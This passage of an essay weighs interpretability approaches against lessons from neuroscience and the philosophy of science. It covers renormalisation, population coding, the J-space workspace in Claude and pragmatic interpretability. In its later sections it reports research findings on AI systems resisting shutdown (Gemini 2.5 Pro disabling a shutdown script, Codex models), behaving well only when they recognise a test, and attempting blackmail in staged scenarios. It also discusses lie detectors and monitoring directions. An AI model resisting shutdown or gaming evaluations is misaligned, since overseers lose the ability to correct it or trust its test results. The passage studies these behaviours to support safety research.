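| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

If the number of features stays fixed, interference vanishes in the infinite network and a theorist would count it as a finite-size error, but if the number of features grows with the width, interference remains at any width. Theorists already use *joint limits*, in which two quantities grow together, for other pairs such as the amount of data and the number of weights, which they let grow in a fixed ratio. To decide which limit suits a language model, we would need to know how the number of features it stores changes with its width, and the field theory doesn't supply that relationship.

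Learning mechanics, the theory proposed in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, is meant to support the study of mechanisms, not replace it. The paper compares learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and says that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Its main contribution would be to test the assumptions behind feature descriptions, including that features are directions, that each is active on few inputs, that researchers can locate them in particular parts of a network, and that complex computations consist of simpler ones. A theory of training might derive these assumptions for some networks and show where they fail for others. It cannot yet do this in general, and the paper lists how to define a learned feature mathematically as an open problem.

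### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues want more than average-case predictions. Their programme, *scale-aware interpretability*, distinguishes two kinds of renormalisation. A network performs *implicit* renormalisation on its data when training leads it to keep some patterns and ignore others. A researcher's tool performs *explicit* renormalisation on the trained network, for instance by grouping units or keeping only the strongest directions in a layer.

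A network has an implicit cutoff, which is the finest detail it has learned, given its size, data and training. A tool for describing the network has an explicit cutoff, which is the finest detail the tool is meant to describe. Setting the explicit cutoff coarser than the implicit one is a reasonable way to get a simpler description, but setting it finer risks describing noise as if the network had learned it.

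Limited data can create an implicit cutoff. To distinguish a correlation of size c from chance, a learner needs roughly 1/c² examples. If text behaved like the Ising chain with K = 1, detecting the correlation between symbols 8 places apart would take about 80 examples. At 16 places it would take about 6,000, and at 32 places about 37 million. A network trained on a million examples would therefore have too little data to learn the correlation at 32 places. Greenspan and colleagues cite a more realistic analysis, which uses artificial data with a tree-like grammar. There too, a finite training set limits the distance over which a network can learn connections between symbols.

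Their clearest case of implicit renormalisation is the *diffusion model*, a network that generates images. Its developers add increasing amounts of random noise to pictures and train the network to remove it. Noise destroys fine detail first. If each pixel receives noise with a standard deviation of 1, a single pixel that differs from its surroundings by 0.1 is lost. But the average of a patch of 10,000 pixels has noise of only 0.01, so a patch that differs by the same amount is still easy to see. The noise level therefore acts as a scale, and the network fills in finer detail as it removes the noise.

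This picture has experimental support. Researchers used the same tree-like data to predict that if someone adds noise to an image and then has the network remove it, the kind of object shown will survive up to a critical amount of noise and then be lost in a sharp transition. They confirmed this on real data. However, the developers of a diffusion model impose the sequence of noise levels. Nobody trains a language model to work from coarse to fine in this way, so the idea's success for diffusion models doesn't establish that language models have a comparable scale. Greenspan and colleagues also say that the parallel with physics is incomplete even for diffusion models.

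The guarantee they hope for rests on a property they call *hierarchical conditional independence*. Once we know the coarse variables, fine details in one region should have only a small, bounded influence on the large-scale behaviour we care about. They think their framework would add to causal abstraction a scale that orders many levels and a bound on the error at each.

For now, this guarantee is a proposal. Greenspan and colleagues plan a toy model in which researchers know the correct hierarchy of features, so they can see how a network learns it. They also plan a general tool, comparable to a sparse autoencoder, that would extract descriptions at several scales from real networks. They leave both to future work, and warn that guarantees proved in idealised cases may weaken in realistic ones.

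### Who chooses the scale?

The strongest reason for doubt is that neural networks have no given scale, so researchers can invent many. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* avoids the word "field" because the units within a layer have no meaningful distance between them. Researchers could instead order a network's parts by variance, Fisher information, length of text or layer. If they try several and report the one that gives the neatest description, the apparent separation of scales might result from their search.

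Greenspan and colleagues accept that the right scale is not obvious. They reply that researchers will have to discover it and justify it by experiment, and that it may combine several scales now in use. They add that physics is more flexible than the objection assumes, since different ways of coarse-graining a physical system often lead to the same large-scale theory. Locality can also depend on the choice of variables. A smoothing procedure for the two-dimensional Ising model can be local in one set of variables but highly non-local when written in terms of spins.

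This is a good answer to the claim that renormalisation cannot begin without a given distance, but a weaker reason to expect renormalisation to succeed. Physicists know that many schemes agree because they have worked out the results for particular systems, and nobody has done this for language models. Greenspan and colleagues themselves expect different choices of scale in a network to usually give different results, with only some converging.

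They also offer several explanations for why discarding fine detail might damage a network's performance. The scale may be wrong, the cutoff may be in the wrong place, or the measure of relevance may not suit the computation. The discarded detail may also include a "dangerously irrelevant" feature, one that shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. These diagnoses are useful, but they mean that a failed test counts against one scheme and not against the general approach. To make a success informative, researchers would need to fix the scale, the behaviour and the permitted error in advance, then search for a disturbance below the cutoff that pushes the error past that limit.

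## The view from neuroscience that populations are the right level

Neuroscientists also have to choose a scale, and for most of the twentieth century they usually chose the single neuron. CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), the outline of a conference debate, contrasts this Sherringtonian approach with a newer Hopfieldian one. Charles Sherrington explained reflexes by tracing the connections between neurons. John Hopfield, a physicist, showed that a network can store memories as stable patterns of activity across all its units.

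A Sherringtonian explains a behaviour by identifying the neurons involved, what each one computes and how they connect. A Hopfieldian treats the activity of a whole population as one point in a space with an axis for each neuron, and explains the behaviour by how that point moves. David Barack and John Krakauer drew this contrast and favour the Hopfieldian side. Both sides accept that brains contain neurons and populations. For a Hopfieldian, the wiring explains why the activity moves as it does, and that movement explains the behaviour.

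### One decision, two explanations

In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of dots. Most move at random, but some drift together to the left or right, and the monkey has to look in the direction of the drift. On the Sherringtonian account, neurons in one visual area respond to leftward or rightward motion and pass their signals to a second area. Each neuron there adds up the difference between the two signals until its firing reaches a threshold, and then the monkey moves its eyes.

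However, many neurons in the second area don't show this steady rise. It appears only when researchers combine their activity. Suppose one neuron fires at rates of 5, 4 and 7 at three successive times, and another at 1, 4 and 3. Neither rises steadily, but their average goes 3, 4, 5. For a Hopfieldian, the accumulated evidence is the population's position along one direction, and no single neuron has to represent it.

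This view is persuasive because the path of the population's activity can stay the same when researchers record different neurons. If only two quantities drive the activity of thousands of neurons, nearly any hundred of them will trace the same two-dimensional path, apart from stretching and rotation. In Woodward's terms, the individual neurons would be conditionally irrelevant to the behaviour, given the state of the population.

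Recordings alone can't establish that populations are the right level, because two neurons that look interchangeable could affect the rest of the brain differently. Experiments with brain–computer interfaces come closer. In these experiments, a computer translated activity in monkeys' motor cortex into movements of a cursor. When experimenters changed the translation, the monkeys learned the new one within hours if it used patterns of activity that the population already produced, but had much more trouble if it required new patterns. The existing patterns therefore limit what an animal can quickly learn, a limit that would be hard to predict from a list of what each neuron responds to.

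Sherringtonians can point to neurons that seem to have clear individual roles, such as grid cells, which fire when an animal reaches any point on a regular lattice of places. Hopfieldians reply that grid cells can develop when a whole population learns to track position, so they may be a by-product of the population's solution. Hopfieldians also argue that their descriptions are more general, since every circuit's activity moves through a space of possible states, but some populations may have no simple circuit description. This argument is weaker, because the fact that a kind of description is available for every possible circuit is not evidence about how any particular circuit works.

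*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) recommends choosing the level of description that best matches parts of the brain to steps of the task. For example, theorists had long thought that listeners must cut speech into segments, and neuroscientists made progress on how the brain does this by ignoring the detailed wiring and studying the rhythms of large groups of neurons. Explaining a spinal reflex might well require studying the detailed wiring instead.

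### How feature descriptions fared in the brain

The idea that a neuron detects a feature owes much to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who began recording from the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. They found neurons that responded to a bar or edge at a particular angle in a particular part of the animal's view, called the neuron's *receptive field*. They suggested that such a neuron adds up signals from a row of earlier cells, each sensitive to a small spot.

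Modellers often describe the earlier cells by a "difference of Gaussians", a narrow bell curve of positive weights minus a wider one. A crude version gives the centre a weight of 1 and each neighbour a weight of −0.5. If the brightness along a row is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the four inner cells output 0, −0.5, 0.5 and 0, so they respond only at the edge. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues point out in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that it is an extra step to claim that real cells detect edges by computing this difference. In their view, all models simplify, so critics should ask whether a model is accurate about the features its user attributes to the brain.

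Describing a neuron by its receptive field idealises it as a fixed filter with one label. This works for simple patterns in a laboratory, but objects outside the receptive field can change a neuron's response, and filters fitted to simple patterns often predict responses to photographs poorly. Colaço and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which a deep neural network predicted responses to new images much better than traditional models did. But the network is much harder to understand than a filter, so it is unclear whether it also explains the responses better.

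In the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and memory, a single label often fails even as a rough summary of a neuron. Many neurons there have *mixed selectivity*, meaning that they respond to combinations of variables. These responses can be useful. Suppose neuron A fires if the first of two objects is a square, neuron B fires if the second is, and a later neuron should fire only if exactly one is. No weighted sum of A and B can do this with a single threshold, because each weight would have to exceed the threshold on its own, and then their sum would exceed it too. Adding a neuron C that fires only when both objects are squares solves the problem, because A + B − 2C is 1 when exactly one object is a square and 0 otherwise.

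In one experiment, monkeys saw two pictures in sequence and later had to recognise or recall them. The activity of their prefrontal neurons varied in fewer independent ways on error trials. That difference disappeared when researchers left the nonlinear mixed responses out of the analysis. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that these responses help with the task.

Neuron C adds a variable that the later neuron needs, so this kind of mixed selectivity isn't a side effect of limited space, as superposition is. A list containing only A and B would fully describe both objects but leave out a step in the computation. Whether C counts as "mixed" also depends on the researcher's list, since C is perfectly selective if the list includes "both are squares".

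Descriptions of low-dimensional population activity don't label individual neurons. Before a monkey reaches for a target, activity in its motor areas settles into a state that depends on the planned movement, and later activity follows a path from that state. Researchers usually find the few directions in which activity varies most, average over repeated trials and treat the rest as noise. The activity stays on or near a surface called a *manifold*.

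A simple task can make neural activity look simpler than it is. If a monkey reaches for eight targets, the eight average states at any moment fit in a seven-dimensional space, even if the researcher records a million neurons. When Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) showed mice thousands of photographs and recorded about 10,000 neurons, the variance along the nth principal direction fell roughly as 1/n. As in the earlier example of a layer with 1,000 directions, there was no obvious cutoff for how many directions to keep.

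### Replacing neurons with a field

Distance means something in the cortex, unlike in an ordinary layer of an artificial network. Nearby neurons are more likely to connect and often respond to similar things, so theorists can replace them with a field over the cortical surface. In the early 1970s Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan wrote equations for interacting populations of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Shun-ichi Amari's 1977 version combines the two populations:

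τ ∂u(x,t)/∂t = −u(x,t) + ∫ w(x − y) f(u(y,t)) dy + I(x,t)

- u(x,t) is the average activation, roughly the voltage, of neurons near position x at time t.
- τ sets how quickly activation decays.
- w(x − y) is the strength of the connection from position y to position x. It is usually positive at short distances and negative at longer ones.
- f converts activation into a firing rate.
- I(x,t) is input from elsewhere.

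The equation can describe a simple memory. Suppose neurons fire at rate 1 when u is above 0.5 and don't fire otherwise. Let w be 1 up to a distance of 1, −0.5 from there to a distance of 3, and 0 beyond that. An active patch of width 2 can then sustain itself with no input. At its edge, the nearer half of the patch contributes 1 and the farther half contributes −0.5, so u is exactly at the threshold. u is higher inside the patch and lower outside it. The patch could sit anywhere, so its position could store something like a direction that an animal has to remember.

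This memory is perfect only in the idealised field. In a finite population, random firing makes the patch wander, and uneven wiring pulls it towards certain positions.

How much random firing matters depends on the number of neurons and how closely they vary together. If N neurons each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]. The table shows the typical fluctuation of the average as a percentage of a single neuron's.

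| Correlation between pairs | 100 neurons | 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 32% |

Averaging works well when there are many neurons and they vary almost independently. If the correlation between them is 0.1, averaging over a hundred times as many makes almost no difference. Averages over small populations are unreliable even when the neurons are uncorrelated. If ten independent neurons each have a 10% chance of firing in some short interval, one fires on average, but about 35% of the time none do.

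Synchrony can make an average firing rate misleading even when it is correct. Suppose 1,000 neurons each fire ten times a second. If their timing is independent, about ten fire in any given millisecond. If they are synchronised, all 1,000 fire together ten times a second. The average rate is the same in both cases, but a receiving neuron that needs 50 signals within a millisecond will respond only to the synchronised group. To explain that response, a theorist would have to add timing to the field description.

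### Representation engineering

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues brought the Hopfieldian view into AI as *representation engineering*. They saw research on individual neurons and circuits as Sherringtonian and proposed starting with patterns across whole layers instead. To find a direction for honesty, for example, they gave a language model prompts that called for honest or dishonest answers and looked for the direction that best captured the difference in activations. They could then monitor honesty by measuring activity along this direction, or try to increase it by steering.

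Researchers have since applied similar methods to character. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues found "persona vectors" for traits such as flattery, and used them to monitor and change a model's behaviour. In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same directions encode an emotion whether it is attributed to the user, a fictional character or the model's assistant persona.

Finding a direction that changes a network's behaviour does not by itself explain the mechanism. Vilas and colleagues complain that many interpretability researchers locate a component with a causal effect without working out what it does or how it interacts with other components. They cite research on a GPT model in which knowing which layers carried a fact was not enough to predict where editing the fact would work.

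### A workspace in a language model

A more ambitious population description is based on *global workspace theory*, a theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for something with the same function in Anthropic's Claude models, but takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences.

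They began with representations that the model could put into words. Let h be the activation vector at some layer and h_final the vector at the last layer, which determines the next word. They calculated

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

over 1,000 texts, including effects on later positions in each text. J estimates how a small change to h usually affects what the model goes on to write. Combined with the model's final step, which turns h_final into scores for words, it gives one direction for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. They call this tool the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. The *J-space* consists of the activations that a few of these directions can build, usually at most 25, with no negative strengths.

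The averaging removes effects specific to one context, but it also hides effects that cancel out across contexts. If a direction raises the score of "bank" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens misses it.

In one experiment, Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" was prominent in the J-lens at intermediate layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the experimenters swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They corrected for the overlap between the two directions, which is necessary when features are not perpendicular.

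To test whether the J-space had a special role, they also found directions for concepts without using the lens and split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They tried these on two tasks. The first was to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. The second was to answer two-step questions like the one about the spider.

| What they swapped | Replacement among top 5 words when naming an item | Replacement's answer ranked first in two-step questions |
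|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space strengths held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of the concept directions in the first task and 10–15% in the second. This is good evidence against ranking directions by variance, as researchers often do to simplify population activity. The naming result is partly expected, because Gurnee and colleagues built the lens from effects on words. The two-step questions are a better test, since the model never writes the intermediate word. Swapping that word also took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so its direction probably did not just encode the answer.

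A workspace should make the same information available to many processes. To test this, the experimenters made the same kind of swap in prompts that asked different questions about a concept, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The answer that fit the replacement concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

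They also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. The strongest version, which covered the most layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or judgements of whether a text was positive. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps. In a staged scenario, removing directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" increased blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, apparently because the model no longer recognised the scenario as a test.

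Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning but not automatic processing. They admit that they can't predict which tasks will need it. They also suggest that "automatic" could just mean "does not need the J-space". That would make the conclusion true by definition, so testing it requires a way to classify tasks that doesn't depend on the J-space.

### How far the comparison with the brain goes

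Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory of the brain, assess the work with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), written at Anthropic's invitation. They call the finding a landmark. But their theory predicts specialised workspace neurons with long connections, and the J-space has no dedicated units. The brain also sustains its workspace through loops of activity, which are largely absent from Claude.

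The commentators initially doubted that the J-space shows *ignition*, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then mixed the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, they stayed close to the activations for one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. The commentators accept this as evidence of an all-or-nothing transition.

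Capacity is harder to compare, because the number of active J-lens directions is a poor measure of the number of ideas. About 25 directions are active at once, while human working memory typically holds three or four items. But when the model read a list of animals, the J-lens soon contained nearly every animal on the list, including ones the model had not yet reached. The model was probably representing the category "animal", which the lens expressed as many separate words. When the words were unrelated, only about six were present across all the layers examined, and one or two in any single layer.

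The lens also treats the workspace as an unordered collection of words, so it would give the same list for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". It can miss concepts that have no single-word name, and some readouts make no sense to human readers. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in any layer, so it leaves out most of the network's activity. It also describes reasoning only approximately, because swapping randomly chosen concepts of the same kind changed the answer as predicted in 70% of two-step questions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

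Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Readable information that the system may not use

Neuroscientists have learned to be careful about interpreting information they can decode from the brain. A brain scanner measures blood flow in small cubes of tissue, each containing many thousands of neurons. In *pattern analysis*, researchers train a probe to tell from these measurements which picture a person is looking at. As with an artificial network, the probe's success doesn't show that the brain uses the information. The probe can also compare distant parts of the brain in ways that no neuron does. Kieval warns more generally in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks* that uncritical assumptions about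 when to abstract from brain data can bias conclusions about what the brain represents.

Defenders of population descriptions reply that researchers can intervene on a readable pattern to check whether it matters. Gurnee and colleagues did this with passages of Spanish text. "Spanish" was readable in the J-space in four kinds of task, and they replaced it with "French" in each. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence.

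The model must use information about the passage's language somehow when it continues the passage, or it would not keep writing in Spanish, but the swap shows that it does not rely on the J-space direction for "Spanish" to do so. In terms of the earlier distinction, the experimenters ruled out one vehicle, and the same content must have another outside the J-space. They could explain the continuation only by finding that other vehicle and showing that changing it changes the language the model writes.

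## The view that a description is a tool judged by its use

The direction for "Spanish" in Claude is a good guide to which author the model will name but a bad one to which language it will continue writing in. Pragmatists about science don't find this odd, because they treat a description as a tool, judge it by how well it serves some purpose, and don't expect it to serve every purpose. Strevens also judges a model relative to what we want to explain, but he lets it distort only what makes no difference to the thing being explained. Pragmatists also allow some distortion of things that do make a difference.

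### Three philosophers on useful falsehoods

Angela Potochnik, whose idea of focusing Fleisher borrowed to defend LIME, gives a general version of this view in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017). Almost everything that happens has more causes than a human mind can follow. Scientists therefore pick out one *causal pattern*, a regularity in how some factors affect others, and misdescribe whatever would obscure it. Potochnik thinks they need not correct the falsehood later, even if they could, because a more accurate model might make the pattern harder to see. People with other aims will pick out other patterns in the same system and need other falsehoods. For example, a researcher who studies how a language model refuses harmful requests might ignore how the requests are worded, even if the wording slightly changes the chance of a refusal. Someone who studies how attackers get round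 refusals would have to include the wording.

Mazviita Chirimuuta's book *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) is about neuroscience. As Chirimuuta explains in *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, scientists idealise because they usually want to control things, for instance to treat disease, and complexity gets in the way. No model can represent the whole complexity of a neural system, so she doesn't require good theories to show things exactly as they are independently of us. Every theory in neuroscience would fail that test. Her alternative, *haptic realism*, compares research to exploring an object by touch. The object is real, but what we learn depends on how we handle it. Scientists also make the object itself simpler, for instance by breeding laboratory animals in which some causal relationships are easier to see than in wild ones, so a simple model doesn't show that the brain is simple.

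Introducing his book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), Michael Kirchhoff says that the concepts of representation and computation are idealisations, like treating a planet as a point mass in physics. On his view the brain does not literally compute, and neurons do not literally send messages.

His main example, in Rorotoko's *The Idealized Mind*, is the "spike train", which he describes as a neuron's firing averaged over repeated trials. Suppose a neuron fires once per trial, in the first 10 milliseconds on half the trials and in the next 10 on the other half. Scientists who average the trials get half a spike in each interval, but no other neuron ever receives half a spike. However, neuroscientists also use "spike train" for the spikes on a single trial, and those do affect other neurons. The example is a good argument against treating an average as a signal, but not against neural signals in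 general.

The list of feature strengths that a sparse autoencoder produces exists only in the researcher's tool. The network's next layer receives the activation vector, not the list. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether that layer uses the vector's components along the features' directions.

The three philosophers disagree about how much a successful model tells us about what is there. Suppose engineers find that adding a certain direction reliably makes a language model write in French. On Potochnik's view, they have found a real causal pattern, though only one of many. On Chirimuuta's view, the result is reproducible but partly a product of how the engineers handled the network, so they can't conclude that the network consists of features when nobody is steering it. Kirchhoff is a scientific realist, who thinks science can reasonably aim at approximately true descriptions.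 But if we extend his view from brains to networks, the claim that the direction *represents* French would not be literally true. His point about computation doesn't carry over, because a neural network is a computer program and does literally compute.

Burnston (2024), reviewing *The Brain Abstracted*, objects that Chirimuuta makes claims about reality that her own view seems to rule out, such as the claim that the brain could not be a computer. He also thinks she assumes too readily that deep networks are unintelligible, when researchers are still looking for compressed descriptions of them. Chirimuuta also argues that we have no view of the brain that is independent of a model. This argument is weaker for artificial networks, because researchers can read every weight and rerun the network as often as they like.

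Wolfgang Stegemann, in a published comment on Kirchhoff's introduction, objects that a physicist who sets friction to zero knows what friction is and can measure it. It is much less clear what someone is idealising when they say that a neuron represents an edge. They might mean that its firing correlates with edges, that its state is about edges, or that it plays a certain role in the system. Stegemann calls this a category error, not an idealisation. His objection is stronger against a feature's label than against its direction, because the interference between two directions is a number and we know what it means to set it to zero.

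### Reflex theory

Chirimuuta's main cautionary example of a neat model is the reflex theory of the early twentieth century. Physiologists had found that after they cut an animal's spinal cord off from its brain, a given touch still produced much the same movement each time. Reflex theorists proposed that all behaviour, and the working of the whole brain, consists of such reactions, combined and modified by learning. According to Burnston's summary, opponents replied that the brain does not work like these simple spinal reactions, and that such reactions cannot account for the complex agency of a whole animal. In *Reflex theory, cautionary tale* (2021), Chirimuuta concludes that the theory did not live up to its own ambitions.

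She classes this mistake as one of decomposition, rather than abstraction or idealisation. Reflex theorists simplified a complex system by dividing it into supposed elementary parts. These parts were easy to demonstrate in the prepared animal, and doctors still test the knee-jerk reflex. The mistake was to infer that an intact animal consists of such parts. Even Sherrington called the simple reflex a convenient fiction, because the parts of the nervous system are all connected.

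A list of features is also a decomposition of the network. A researcher who finds that a direction controls the output on one narrow set of prompts is in a similar position to the physiologist with the prepared animal. The finding may be correct and useful, but it is weak evidence that the network is made of such directions.

Chirimuuta has since asked whether newer models of the brain make a similar mistake, and worries that computational and dynamical models leave out how changeable neural systems are. This matters less for a trained network, whose weights stay fixed during use, unless someone reuses a feature description after further training.

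### An explanation as a stand-in for the network

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, an early pragmatist case about AI, Andrés Páez argues that explanations in the traditional sense must be true, and that nobody can give true explanations of an opaque model's individual decisions. He proposes aiming for understanding instead, which can rest on what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods". The second claim looks too strong now that researchers can trace some decisions by intervening on activations. But Páez is still right that a doctor and a computer scientist need different things from an explanation.

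*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the pragmatist idea into a measurable standard. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "responses" in the salmon's brain because it did not correct for the large number of statistical tests. The paper warns of similar false findings in interpretability, including some from networks with random weights.

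It treats an explanation as a *surrogate*, a simpler model that stands in for the network when someone has questions about it. Three choices define the task:

- μ is the set of questions, with a weight for each. A question might be "what does the network output on this input?" or "what would it output if we set this unit to zero?"
- E is the set of allowed explanations, such as circuits or lists of directions. Human limits come in here, since researchers can restrict E to descriptions that a person could follow.
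- D measures the error between two answers.

The score of an explanation e is its average error:

L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

The best explanation is the member of E with the lowest L. If its L is still too high, no explanation in E is adequate for those questions. As with Strevens's targets, people choose μ, E and D, but the network then determines how well an explanation does. For example, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L when the questions are equally weighted interchange interventions and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

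An example adapted from the paper shows how much the questions matter. A network refuses harmful requests, which make up 30% of all requests. Two units, A and B, each switch on when a request is harmful, and the network refuses if either is on. A researcher proposes the description "A is the harmfulness feature, and the network refuses exactly when A is on".

| Intervention | The network refuses | Prediction from the description | Requests where they differ |
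|---|---|---|---|
| None | harmful requests | harmful requests | 0% |
| Switch A on | everything | everything | 0% |
| Switch A off | harmful requests | nothing | 30% |
| Switch B on | everything | harmful requests | 70% |
| Switch B off | harmful requests | harmful requests | 0% |

If the only question is what the network does normally, the description has no error, and someone who wants to predict refusals can safely read A. If all five questions count equally, the average error is 20%. The description would badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether an attacker could stop the refusals by deleting A. The attack would fail because B is enough on its own to produce them.

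Here we know about B, so we can easily choose questions that expose the mistake. The paper concedes that in a large network, where a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it. Its framework requires researchers to report which questions they chose, but doesn't stop them from choosing ones that favour their own explanation. Like Sullivan's test, the framework starts from a purpose, but it measures only fidelity to the network, so a separate study is needed to test whether anyone understands the explanation.

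### The turn to practical tests

In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks researchers to start from a goal that matters for the safety of future, much more capable AI. It recommends then choosing a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal, and trying the simplest methods first.

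The first of the team's three main pieces of evidence came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the best direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers understood very little about how the model recognised tests.

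This is good evidence that a crude description can be useful, but it also shows that usefulness can be hard to judge. Nobody knows how often the model would misbehave if it believed it was unobserved. Google DeepMind considers the possibility that the direction also contained something related to misalignment and so caused the bad behaviour itself, though the team thinks this did not happen. But other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests and did not make it attempt blackmail, so researchers needed some idea of what each direction did before they could interpret the result.

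The second piece of evidence is the team's own experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations from a few directions. It came to think that it could not tell how much a given improvement in accuracy mattered. It learned more by testing a practical prediction that probes built from a few autoencoder features would work better on new kinds of data than ordinary probes. They mostly did not, though the team cites a classifier for personal information as a partial exception. Even there, the autoencoder version did worse on English-only data. The team still values autoencoders for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal signals for whether it can recall facts about a person or place.

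The third case needed no feature description. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction to follow first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation may not extend to other models.

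The statement gives the team's rough view that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. The team is content to work with the legible part and ignore the rest or limit its effects. In Potochnik's terms, the team focuses on a few causal patterns and does not plan to restore the others.

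*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda. *Automated Interpretability Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposes judging explanations by whether experts can use them to find a model's errors and whether automated tools can then fix those errors.

Leo Gao defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that researchers are finding increasingly simple and faithful circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A commenter on Gao's essay replied that AI systems contain far more detail than any human could hold in mind, which is close to Potochnik's reason for accepting idealisations. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that asking for practical benefits steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin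 could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

### Descriptions that work by luck

A false description can work by luck and then fail without warning. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now" in a model's written reasoning. Suppose 98 of the 100 lies in a benchmark come with an admission. A direction that researchers have labelled "lying", but that responds to admissions, catches 98% of the lies. If a later model admits to only 10% of its lies, the direction catches only 10%. Nobody could have predicted this drop from the benchmark score, but someone who knew that the direction responded to admissions would have expected it.

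Pragmatists can reply that the benchmark was too narrow. The DeepMind team tells researchers to test on different data and to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the real goal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that they should report uncertainty and run the same method on networks that lack the mechanism. These checks would expose some lucky results, but a comparison with random networks probably wouldn't expose this one, because the detector does find admissions, and admissions accompany lies in the benchmark.

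A better reply is that pragmatists have their own reasons to find out what a direction responds to, because knowing this is useful. They can add questions such as "what happens when the model lies without admitting it?" As they add more questions about interventions, their standard comes closer to causal abstraction. A demanding pragmatist and a realist may then differ little in practice.

But someone has to think of the right question before the failure happens, and unlike the virial expansion for a gas, a list of passed tests doesn't show where to look for it.

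### Rare but dangerous behaviour

If a description is judged by its use, one that is good enough for predicting average behaviour may be useless for finding rare dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous on 1 request in 10,000. One description implies that the model never does this. Another predicts every dangerous case correctly but is wrong about 2% of ordinary requests.

| Questions | Error of "never dangerous" | Error of the other description |
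|---|---|---|
| Requests as they normally arrive | 0.01% | 2% |
| Half ordinary requests, half dangerous cases | 50% | 1% |

The description that misses every dangerous case scores 200 times better on normal requests. Pragmatists would reply that normal requests are the wrong test for a safety team, which should give dangerous cases more weight or use the largest error instead of the average.

This is right, but the team can give dangerous cases more weight only after finding some. It would have to try about 30,000 random requests to have a 95% chance of finding even one. If the model behaves dangerously only when it classifies a request as not part of a test, more testing of the same kind may never reveal a case.

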